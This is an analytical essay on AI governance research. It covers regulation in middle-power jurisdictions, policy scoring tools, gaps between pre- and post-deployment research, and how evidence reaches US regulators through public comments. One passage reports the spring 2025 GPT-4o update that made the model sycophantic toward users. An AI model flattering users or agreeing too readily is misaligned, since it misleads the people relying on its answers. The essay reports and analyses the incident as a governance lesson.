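### Jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The AGORA maps mainly cover the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers. Other countries have to govern models that foreign companies built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions in this position, including the EU. The paper defines a "middle power" as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer but with enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy their models.

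They analysed individual provisions instead of whole documents so that they could record who has a duty and whether it is binding. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that too. Specialists in individual jurisdictions helped check the results, which describe the situation on 30 July 2026.

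Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have them in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and existing definitions tend to be in strategies and guidance. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

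The bans address what a person does with an AI system almost four times as often as what a system is able to do. A ban on use lets police prosecute someone who uses AI to make sexual images of children, while a ban on capabilities could stop a company from releasing a model that can make them. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement mostly has to wait until harm has occurred.

It is less clear that these gaps are a sign of immaturity. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers have little hope of constraining foreign developers and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. On that view, a government that regulates users and leaves developers alone has made a sensible choice. Schwab and colleagues think that countries can close some gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Their map can show that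 a duty is missing, but not whether a country with no frontier developer would gain from having it.

Four in five of the bodies responsible for these provisions had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Governments may simply have added AI to the workload of old regulators, but those regulators may also have inspectors and legal powers that new AI institutes lack. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate models had no power to act on the results.

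### Scoring whole countries and single bills

Two other works from 2026 offer reusable scoring methods. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* scores all of a country's policies together. Scoring the United States only on President Biden's executive order on AI safety, for example, would have missed the agency powers, procurement rules and voluntary standards that remained after his successor revoked the order in January 2025.

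The framework also scores legal force separately from detail. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it contains no fines for companies; the government can request information, issue guidance and name those that do not comply. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, and in January 2026 it published one for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own. A single scale would have to rank one country above the other. Separate scores can show that Singapore's guidance may be more specific even though no company has to follow it.

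The scorer must tie each score to a particular provision and record the search, the missing evidence and a cutoff date. This makes the scores easy to challenge. Broader indices are also meant to capture what governments do in practice. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence on implementation. With indices this broad, a reader can't easily tell whether a high score comes from a specific legal duty or from something else.

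*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for assessing single bills. The tool, built at Harvard, measures how strongly a text emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a weighted checklist; under safety and security, for example, testing and evaluation carries 25% of the weight and whistleblower protection 10%. The researchers trained the tool on 91 policies they had chosen as exemplars, then ran it on 883 US public-sector documents from AGORA and spot-checked the results against the archive's own tags.

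The weights strongly affect the scores. A bill with excellent protection for whistleblowers and nothing on testing tends to score lower on safety than a bill with the opposite strengths, even if it would prevent more accidents. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the checklists, but the experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise. The researchers publish the weights and the code so that users can substitute their own. They state that the tool measures emphasis, not effectiveness. Several interviewees warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding a line on enforcement to every checklist.

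Drafters also copy from one another, which complicates any count of bills. Carvão and colleagues cite research that traced shared language across 1,804 US state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. If ten legislatures consider the same model bill, a map will show ten documents, even though perhaps only one group of drafters thought about the subject.

### One average, many possible worlds

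Averages can hide even more than counts. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the EU's AI Act, AI companies' safety policies and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement that governments agreed at a 2023 summit. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without doing anything about it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions. The mean of the 609 scores was 0.64 out of 3.

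That mean corresponds to a total of about 390 points, which very different sets of scores can produce, so it may be less damning than it sounds. The three mixes below are invented examples.

| Invented mix | Scores of 0 | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many mentions, no provisions | 219 | 390 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Some of everything | 369 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0.64 |
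| Enforced rules or silence | 479 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0.64 |

In the first mix, nobody has written a working provision on any risk. In the last, 130 scores represent provisions backed by enforcement, enough to give every risk at least four enforceable instruments if they were spread evenly. Most people would call the first mix ungoverned and the last fairly well governed, at least on paper.

The mean is also lower when instruments specialise. Suppose each of the 29 risks had enforceable provisions in exactly one instrument and no mention in the other 20. The mean would be only 0.14, even though every risk had an enforceable rule somewhere. One instrument per risk would not be enough for the world, since a European law gives no direct protection to people in Brazil. But not every instrument needs to cover everything; a summit declaration, for example, doesn't need provisions on banking.

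The post reports that 58% of cells score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2 and 2% score 3. These shares cover the 168 cells that result from grouping the 29 risks into eight categories, and they imply a mean of 0.56 instead of 0.64. Many of these cells are averages, such as the 0.3 that Anthropic's policy receives for economic risks, and the author probably rounded them to whole numbers. An instrument that addressed one economic risk out of several could then appear as "not addressed", so the 58% may well overstate how much the instruments leave unaddressed.

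Two other findings in the post contradict each other. It gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 for alignment and control, above the AI Act's 1.3, but also states that no corporate instrument scores 3 on any risk. An average of 2.3 requires at least one 3. The author has published the scores and the excerpts behind them, so readers can look for the mistake. The post also finds that company rules cover technical safety in detail, while very little from anyone covers economic harm. This broad contrast fits what the MIT project found in a different set of documents. I would put some weight on it and almost none on the 0.64.

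### Document counts and maturity

Maps of governance documents are most useful for showing what is missing. AGORA is meant to include every AI-specific law and regulation that the US federal government has enacted since 2020. Hung and colleagues found no document in it on AI welfare and nine on multi-agent risks, so it is reasonable to conclude that federal rule-makers have barely begun to address these subjects by name. An existing law might still cover some of the harm, but these subjects are a reasonable starting point for a researcher or an official looking for a neglected question.

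A high count is much harder to interpret, because it could come from a serious legal regime or from repeated bills that never passed. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a forum post, similarly complains that the AI Index essentially counts the volume of governance and not its quality. Loose definitions make counts even harder to interpret. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues that blurred ideas of what counts as "AI regulation" mislead the public and create a false sense of safety.

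A field can mature without producing more documents. If a legislature replaces a dozen overlapping guidelines with one clear statute, the count falls but governance probably improves. A better sign of maturity would be a larger share of provisions that name a responsible party, set a duty and give somebody the power to enforce it. Schwab and colleagues come closest to measuring this, and their figure of 22% in binding law would be a useful baseline if someone repeated the study in a few years. Checking whether anyone carries out the binding provisions would require records from regulators rather than more documents.

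## What researchers study compared with what policy needs

Officials who apply AI rules need research on specific questions. A health regulator might need to know how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes in real hospitals, and whether the developer's safety test would have caught them. Several research teams have sorted published work by subject, which gives some idea of how much of it addresses such questions. The teams that looked at timing found more attention to AI systems before release than after. This imbalance is probably real but smaller than the most striking figures imply, and officials also need some pre-release research.

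### Research before and after release

Tests before release can miss problems that appear once people use a system. A model's answers vary with the prompt and the software around it. For instance, a developer's own chatbot may have filters that are missing from another company's app built on the same model.

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compares what five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. It draws on 1,178 papers on risk and reliability, selected from 9,439. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), while attention to bias declined.

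To select papers for their 2025 preprint, Strauss and colleagues first searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for titles or abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". They added all the research that Anthropic and OpenAI had published on their own websites, whatever terms it used. They then kept only papers containing words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half. They used a language model to judge which of the remaining papers dealt with safety or reliability, and to assign each of those to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

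Because each paper could go into only one category, the results make research look more neatly divided than it is. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, but it included papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily), which mainly causes trouble once a product is in use. The testing category was mixed too. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of testing papers dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified.

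A separate keyword search for eight areas of risk or use matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share also classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy (such as hallucinations) | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour (such as sycophancy) | 16 | 6 | 38% |
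| Commercial (such as hiring) | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A company paper on training models faster, for example, lowers the 4%. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, states that 96% of companies' "safety" output stops at pre-deployment concerns. That doesn't follow, because the 96% includes every company paper that matched no keyword, whatever its subject.

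The last column of the table allows a rough correction. If we multiply the number of papers in each area by the share classed as safety research and add the results, we get about 114 papers. The total for safety research, adjusted for authorship in the same way, is 693. So about one safety paper in six mentions one of these areas, which is much more than 4%.

Even that figure is only approximate, because the keywords are crude. The medical terms include "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. It could also pick up papers that don't study deployed systems, such as a laboratory test for hallucinations or a model trained to read financial reports.

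Comparisons between companies and universities are more reliable, since the same keywords apply to both. The universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. The companies published nearly as many papers on accuracy as the universities did, so the topic made up about twice as large a share of their output. One possible reason is that hallucinations make a product worse for paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The company counts are small, however, and the count for Meta is probably too low because the team did not search its website.

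By the same team's count, 16% of company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers, so these results don't show that companies neglect safety research in general. The gaps are in narrower subjects. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards in a released chatbot, and the search for behavioural risks found none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. The journal version, published in 2026, uses the same 1,178 papers, so it covers nothing published after March 2025.

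Khan and colleagues found a similar emphasis in another discipline when they compared academic studies with practitioners' documents. Examples from the academic studies include testing data for bias and setting "quality gates" that a model must pass before release, while the practitioners' documents had more on monitoring, incident response and regular updates. Academic researchers also tended to start from a principle, such as privacy, and look for a method to protect it, such as anonymising data. The practitioners' documents described controls, such as restrictions on who can access a system, often without stating which principle they served.

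The way Khan and colleagues chose the academic studies limits what this contrast can show. They found 117 papers on AI governance by searching 11 information-systems journals and the proceedings of two conferences. Of these, 38 discussed implementation, best practices or governance mechanisms, and they found ten more through the papers' references. Information-systems researchers mostly study how organisations adopt and manage technology. A trial of a diagnostic tool in working hospitals would probably appear in a medical journal, and a study of how courts treat automated decisions in a law review.

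Khan and colleagues discarded two-thirds of the 117 papers on AI governance because those papers met none of the three criteria, and so contained nothing about how to carry out governance.

The contrast over timing also rests on examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell whether 60% or 95% of the academic studies concentrated on the period before release. The first author did the coding, and the team discussed the results until they agreed. Some of the examples are weak. The practitioners' post-deployment measures include daily database backups, which are routine IT maintenance and little evidence that anyone checks how an AI system treats its users. Khan and colleagues also looked for practice documents on the websites of research groups such as GovAI and RAND, so "practice" here includes some research.

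Khan and colleagues also argue that the two literatures are "structurally interdependent" because each supplies what the other lacks. This is a sensible suggestion for a company writing a policy, but the sample is too narrow to show that it holds across the field.

Practical tools have much the same emphasis. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects 226 tools for responsible AI, such as questionnaires, software and detailed guides, and sorts them by intended user and the stage of a system's life they address. Most help designers and developers with data and modelling. Far fewer are for an organisation's leaders, the staff who deploy a system, or the people it affects.

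The method used by Kuehnert and colleagues also adds to the imbalance, because they classified each tool by the stage it addresses, which can differ from the stage at which people use it. A model card, a short document that describes a model and its test results, counts under modelling even though customers read it after release. The method is less able to explain the lack of validation. Only 36.3% of the tools, or about 82, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues also left out tools meant for governments, so regulators can't use the inventory to find tools for their own work.

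Khan and colleagues point out that earlier reviews of the AI governance literature, including those led by Birkstedt, Batool and Papagiannidis, covered only academic work. Those reviews also found much more on principles than on putting them into practice. In *Responsible AI Governance*, only two of the 61 reviewed studies proposed governance tools. Both explained how to govern a system, but neither fully answered who should do it, what they should govern and when. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine earlier reviews from computing and engineering outlets and found that few described mechanisms an organisation could act on. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviews of the same field tend to include many of the same articles.

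### Uses that research has barely reached

Research can also miss whole areas of use. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) looked for studies that evaluate AI systems for foreign policy work, such as negotiation, sanctions and crisis response. It combined 93,684 records, dated 2018 to April 2026, from three overlapping collections: papers from AI conferences and journals, work on AI governance and safety, and research from fields close to diplomacy.

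They screened 79,954 of these records by matching words in titles and abstracts, which produced 1,370 candidates. They then used language models to help judge whether each candidate was relevant to foreign policy and used a relevant method of evaluation. After they checked the results by hand, 12 papers remained.

Five of the 12 papers dealt with real foreign policy. One compared human experts with language models in a simulated war game, and another looked for geopolitical bias in models' responses about territorial disputes. The other seven used games such as *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal, as stand-ins for foreign policy. Another 413 papers covered related subjects, including cyber operations and general negotiation.

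Pozniak and Sania calculate that the 12 papers make up 0.015% of the records they screened. That percentage isn't very informative, because almost any specialised subject would make up a tiny share of the papers at AI conferences. The number 12 is more useful, because it means that a foreign ministry deciding whether to trust an AI system's assessment of a crisis could read all the public evaluations in a week or two.

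The true number may be higher than 12. To check for missed papers, Pozniak and Sania examined 500 records that the word search would have excluded, and found no relevant ones. If those 500 were a random sample, the true miss rate is probably below 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule for samples in which nothing turns up. But the word search excluded about 78,600 records, and 0.6% of that is about 470 papers. That many missed papers are unlikely to exist, but the check shows only that relevant papers are rare among the excluded records, not that the total is close to 12. Pozniak and Sania also note that governments and their suppliers may have carried out classified evaluations.

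Existing evaluations leave out much of what makes diplomacy difficult. Many studies of AI negotiation measure the agreed price or how often the parties reach an agreement, but rarely how long the agreement lasts. Multiple-choice tests can't capture a negotiation in which the parties keep inventing new options. Studies also define success differently, so their results are hard to combine. For example, there is no common measure for comparing an AI system's performance in trade talks with its performance in ceasefire talks.

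Pozniak and Sania attribute part of the problem to how researchers choose their questions. Researchers often start with a model and a suspected flaw, then look for tasks that expose it. Pozniak and Sania suggest starting with an official's work instead. Suppose a ministry wants a tool to review draft agreements. Researchers could test whether the tool cites clauses correctly, keeps track of obligations and refers doubtful wording to a person. They could then compare officials alone, the tool alone, and both together. This would help the ministry decide whether to use the tool and for which tasks.

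Some critics may object to any foreign policy benchmarks because a score would reduce contested political judgments to a technical question. Pozniak and Sania accept this objection for diplomacy as a whole and limit their proposal to narrow tasks under human supervision. That seems reasonable for checking citations, but it is harder to apply to drawing up a list of policy options, another task they suggest, because deciding which options to include is already a political choice.

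Education has somewhat more research, but most of it doesn't address policy. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (Tran, Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reviews 65 peer-reviewed papers on AI in social-emotional learning, which teaches skills such as managing emotions and getting on with other people. Of these papers, 47 (72%) contain no policy implications. The other 18 contain 31 policy points, often without specifying who should act or how. Tran and colleagues want researchers to specify who should act, what they should do, why, and in what setting.

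That would make papers easier for officials to use, but it would not strengthen the findings. A small interview study that ends with confident advice to ministries could do more harm than one that offers none. A good trial of whether a chatbot helps anxious pupils would be useful to a ministry even if the paper never mentioned policy. The 72% therefore measures how researchers write, and only indirectly how useful their work is.

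### Rules that assume a method

Some rules depend on techniques that nobody has developed. Technical AI governance, the field that tries to develop them, covers more than testing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines the field to include work that shows where governments need to intervene, helps them compare policy options, and gives them ways to enforce the rules they choose. Pozniak and Sania used that paper's classification, which divides the field into six capacities: assessing AI systems, giving outsiders access to them, verifying developers' claims, keeping systems secure, turning methods into institutional practice, and monitoring the industry as a whole. They found that the foreign policy papers were overwhelmingly about assessment.

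In *Position*, a paper that called for more technical research and expertise in AI governance, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents with the technology available at the time. They read the EU's AI Act, two US documents (President Biden's executive order on AI and the earlier, non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights") and two sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They looked for passages that relied on a technical method, then checked whether researchers had one.

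They often found that the method was weak or missing. But they chose passages to illustrate the problem and did not count how many requirements could be met, so the paper doesn't show what share of the rules was unworkable. Some of the passages also aren't duties. For example, the one on bias in training data comes from a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose.

Better technology would not solve all of these problems. The recital on bias presupposes a definition of fairness, and people disagree about what fairness requires. China's rules tell companies to use algorithms that "actively transmit positive energy". Researchers can make a model more likely to produce a certain kind of text, but the Chinese authorities decide what counts as positive energy.

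Other requirements were more clearly technical, and three of them show how the position has changed by late 2026.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. A developer can estimate this figure from two numbers it already has, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two together and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵ calculations, so the rule would apply to it.

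Honest developers could therefore comply in 2024, and they still can. But outsiders lacked a method for detecting that somebody was training a large model without reporting it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues mention chips that would report or limit their own calculations. These would help only if they were installed in the relevant data centres, including those outside the regulator's territory. Until then, a regulator has to rely on what developers tell it and on ordinary investigation, such as tracing chip purchases. The equivalent US requirement was part of Biden's executive order and ended with it.

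The EU also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Developers can meet this requirement in late 2026 because their tests have to match the best available ones, not reach a fixed level of reliability. How useful these tests are to a regulator depends on the risk. In 2024, evaluations did not exist for many kinds of harm. By the autumn of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research had published tests made with developers' cooperation, on subjects such as biosecurity. According to Pozniak and Sania, there were still almost no tests for foreign policy in April 2026. A developer could therefore comply with the law and leave some serious risks almost untested.

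The US executive order also asked officials to look for ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Developers can add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can later recognise, and Reuel, Soder and colleagues already saw significant progress on this in 2024. Content without a watermark was hard to detect in every medium they considered. A rule requiring developers to mark their own output is workable in late 2026. Even better watermarks can't support a rule requiring platforms to find all synthetic content, because people who want to deceive others can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. Detectors that don't rely on watermarks would have to keep up with each new generation of models.

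In all three cases, developers who cooperate can comply with the rule, but officials have much more trouble catching those who don't, or judging whether compliance has made anyone safer. More research on evaluation would help officials judge the effect on safety. Catching violators also depends on hardware, inspection powers and agreements with other countries.

Officials also need enough technical knowledge to apply a method once it exists. Reuel, Soder and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in two crashes. The software was wrongly treated as low-risk, so it was not examined more closely. An AI regulator deciding which systems are "high-risk" could make the same mistake even with good tests available.

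### Missing papers and missing knowledge

These studies offer only limited support for a general bias toward the period before deployment. Strauss and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found more attention to that period, and because they looked at different kinds of research, their agreement is some evidence of a general bias. But Pozniak and Sania sorted papers by subject, and Reuel, Soder and colleagues looked for missing methods, so neither study can confirm a bias in timing.

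The 2024 comparison suggests that pre-deployment research addresses a policy need. Lawmakers had asked for reliable evaluations, which researchers didn't have, so companies that put a lot of effort into testing models are working on something regulators want. Critics of these companies have a stronger case when they ask who will study the models once millions of people are using them.

Research published after a model's release doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was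 declining. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously.

However, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked only at tests of the models themselves and deliberately left out effects on users and society. An outsider who asks a released model 1,000 questions and measures its bias is doing research after deployment, but learns little about what happens when an employer uses that model to rank job applicants. Counts of "post-deployment" research often fail to separate studies done after a model's release from studies of the model in its real setting.

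A lack of papers can mean that nobody knows something, or that the people who know haven't published it. Developers know how much computing power they bought and what they paid for moderation. According to Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, only developers can report such things with authority, but their interviews with developers found that these disclosures get low priority unless customers' adoption or legal compliance depends on them. A law requiring disclosure could close much of this publication gap without new research.

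Strauss and colleagues probably count a good deal of this hidden knowledge as missing. They left out system cards, the long reports that companies issue about the testing and safeguards of new models. They also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may have held back research for competitive reasons. Companies also have detailed logs of how people use their products, which outsiders can rarely access.

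Companies don't already know everything outsiders would like to find out. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it had become sycophantic. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI's review of the incident found that the company had relied on favorable comparisons between versions despite some experts' doubts. OpenAI had no specific evaluation that tracked sycophancy in deployment. It had been researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but had not yet made this research part of its release process.

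In this case, Anthropic researchers had already published evidence that people, and the models trained on their preferences, sometimes favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. OpenAI lacked a measurement of its own product and a process for using the existing research, and counting papers can't reveal this kind of failure.

One way to tell the two kinds of gap apart is to ask whether a court order could produce an answer. A developer could probably say how much electricity a training run used, but it could not say whether a year of conversations with a chatbot had made teenagers lonelier, because its logs record what they typed and not what happened in the rest of their lives. Access to the logs would help researchers find out, but they would also have to follow teenagers over time and compare those who used the chatbot with similar teenagers who didn't.

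It is unclear who would pay for such studies. Companies have little reason to publish bad news about their own products. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the public AI safety institutes won't fill the gap either, because their mandates don't include monitoring systems already in use or measuring how those systems affect people. Its main concern is the Global South, where many people live with systems that foreign companies designed. The argument is about mandates, so staff at some institutes may do such work anyway.

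For now, much of what outsiders know about harm from deployed systems comes from databases of reported incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which uses incidents from 2020 to 2026, describes its records as a sample of publicly visible failures. An incident database can show that a kind of harm happens, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many times people used the same systems without trouble. A regulator also needs those numbers to tell whether a rule has reduced harm.

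## How much research reaches policymakers: citations and public comments

Even when researchers have studied the right question, officials may never see the answer, or may see it and decide on other grounds. Most attempts to measure how much research reaches officials count citations in official documents or in submissions to government. These counts detect some kinds of use much better than others.

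Carol Weiss, who had worked with the US government for years, asked in 1979 what it means for policymakers to use research, according to AcaWiki's summary of her paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. A finding can settle a decision, as when an agency refuses to buy a face recognition system because it failed a test. Research can also slowly change how officials think. After ten years of reading about biased software, an official may take it for granted that hiring tools need testing, yet be unable to name a single study. Policymakers can also use research to justify a decision they have already made, as when a minister looks for a paper that supports one.

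Policymakers usually cite a paper that justifies a decision they have already made, because they wanted a source to cite. An agency that publishes its reasons may also cite a paper that settled a decision. Research that gradually changes how officials think is rarely cited, because officials don't give sources for their assumptions. Citation counts therefore give too much weight to justification after the fact and too little to gradual influence. This omission is serious in a field as new as AI governance, where officials are still forming their basic ideas about the technology.

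### Evidence in comments on US AI policy

Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also issue requests for information, often before they have drafted anything. Most comments are public, so researchers can check what evidence each group gave officials.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington searched the US government's official journal for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", which gave 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or request) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

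These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, files without readable text and supplementary attachments. That left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total, so the results describe long submissions, mostly from organisations. The statistical model that compares types of evidence uses the same 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so the other 14 may have had no comments left after the filtering.

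Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then extracted the citations. To test it, the researchers marked 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand in 101 comments. The model found 81% to 90% of these, depending on the kind of text, and about four-fifths of what it extracted matched the hand-marked version. It was about as accurate on web links as on footnotes, so citation format probably doesn't explain the differences between groups.

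Fixed rules sorted most sources by type, for example by treating any page on a government domain as a government resource. Claude, another language model, looked up the sources the rules could not classify, and a hand check of 623 of its answers found three mistakes. The automated method for sorting commenters was less accurate. It chose the right industry code for 84 of 100 test organisations, although a wrong code can still fall within the right broad group.

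Of the 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources. Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared groups at equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate. "Unclear" marks differences that could be due to chance.

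| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 (unclear) | 1.2 (unclear) |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society cite more research and more legal sources than businesses do. The table supports this for research, but for legal sources, only civil society groups and trade associations clearly cite more than businesses. The estimates for government bodies are also very imprecise, with a plausible range for research articles of 2.2 to 14.3 times the business rate.

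Whether industry supplies less evidence depends on whether trade associations count as industry. They typically represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that firms write informally about their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

A comment with few citations can still contain a lot of information. The extraction rules ignored any document that a comment mentioned without a link, footnote or similar marker. They would also miss a company's unreferenced description of how its own model had failed in testing, even if the regulator had no other way to learn about the failure. This weakens the study as a test of "information capture", a form of regulatory capture in which companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical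 material. The study is good evidence that businesses don't overwhelm agencies with citations, but much weaker evidence about unreferenced technical detail, or about the volume of material, since the comparison holds comment length constant.

### Self-citation and preprints

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations. Of the 779 commenters in this analysis, 38 accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some concentration is expected, since an organisation that comments often and at length has more chances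 to cite itself. But even after adjusting for length and total citations, the researchers found large differences between organisations of the same type.

Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict a sentence in the paper's discussion that gives the impression that businesses refer to their own research most often. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), compared with 39% for universities. The 64% figure comes from only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present it as something to study further.

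Preprints made up 42% of all research citations, based on each paper's status on the day of the comment. This share did not differ clearly between groups once the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints, 44% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow. Regulators are therefore receiving much research before other specialists have formally checked it, which is useful if they need recent results but risky if they can't judge the methods themselves.

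Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues note that 42% is close to an earlier finding by Suh and Byrne, which they describe as a rise in preprint citations in AI policy documents from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The two figures may not be comparable. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), counted academic papers, not government documents. It searched for the words "AI" and "policy" and calculated the share of papers that cited at least one preprint, so a paper with one preprint among 60 references counted as much as a paper with many. In machine learning, "policy" also means the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so the search probably caught some papers unrelated to government. If Suh and Byrne used the same method, the closeness of their figure to the one from the comments data is a coincidence.

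### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The title of the Washington study comes from Roger Pielke's account of the roles experts can play in politics. An issue advocate supports one policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice. An honest broker widens the choice by setting out several options and the evidence on each. If an agency asks what to do about AI-generated images, an issue advocate might argue for compulsory watermarks, while an honest broker would compare watermarks with disclosure rules and with doing nothing. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions, such as how often a watermark survives cropping.

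Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues see businesses as issue advocates and universities and government bodies as closer to science arbiters. They see civil society groups as honest brokers, because these groups cited every type of source at a high rate. This last classification is the least convincing. A group campaigning to ban face recognition could cite court cases, government reports, journal articles and news stories, all in favour of a ban. It would look like an honest broker in these data, although it had offered the agency only one option. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment supports, and that they treat citations as a sign of its capacity to widen or narrow the evidence. To identify honest brokers, they would have to read the comments and count the options in each.

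### What agencies do with comments

The Washington team could not test whether the evidence changed any rules, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. A detailed reply to an objection helps with that even if the agency concedes nothing.

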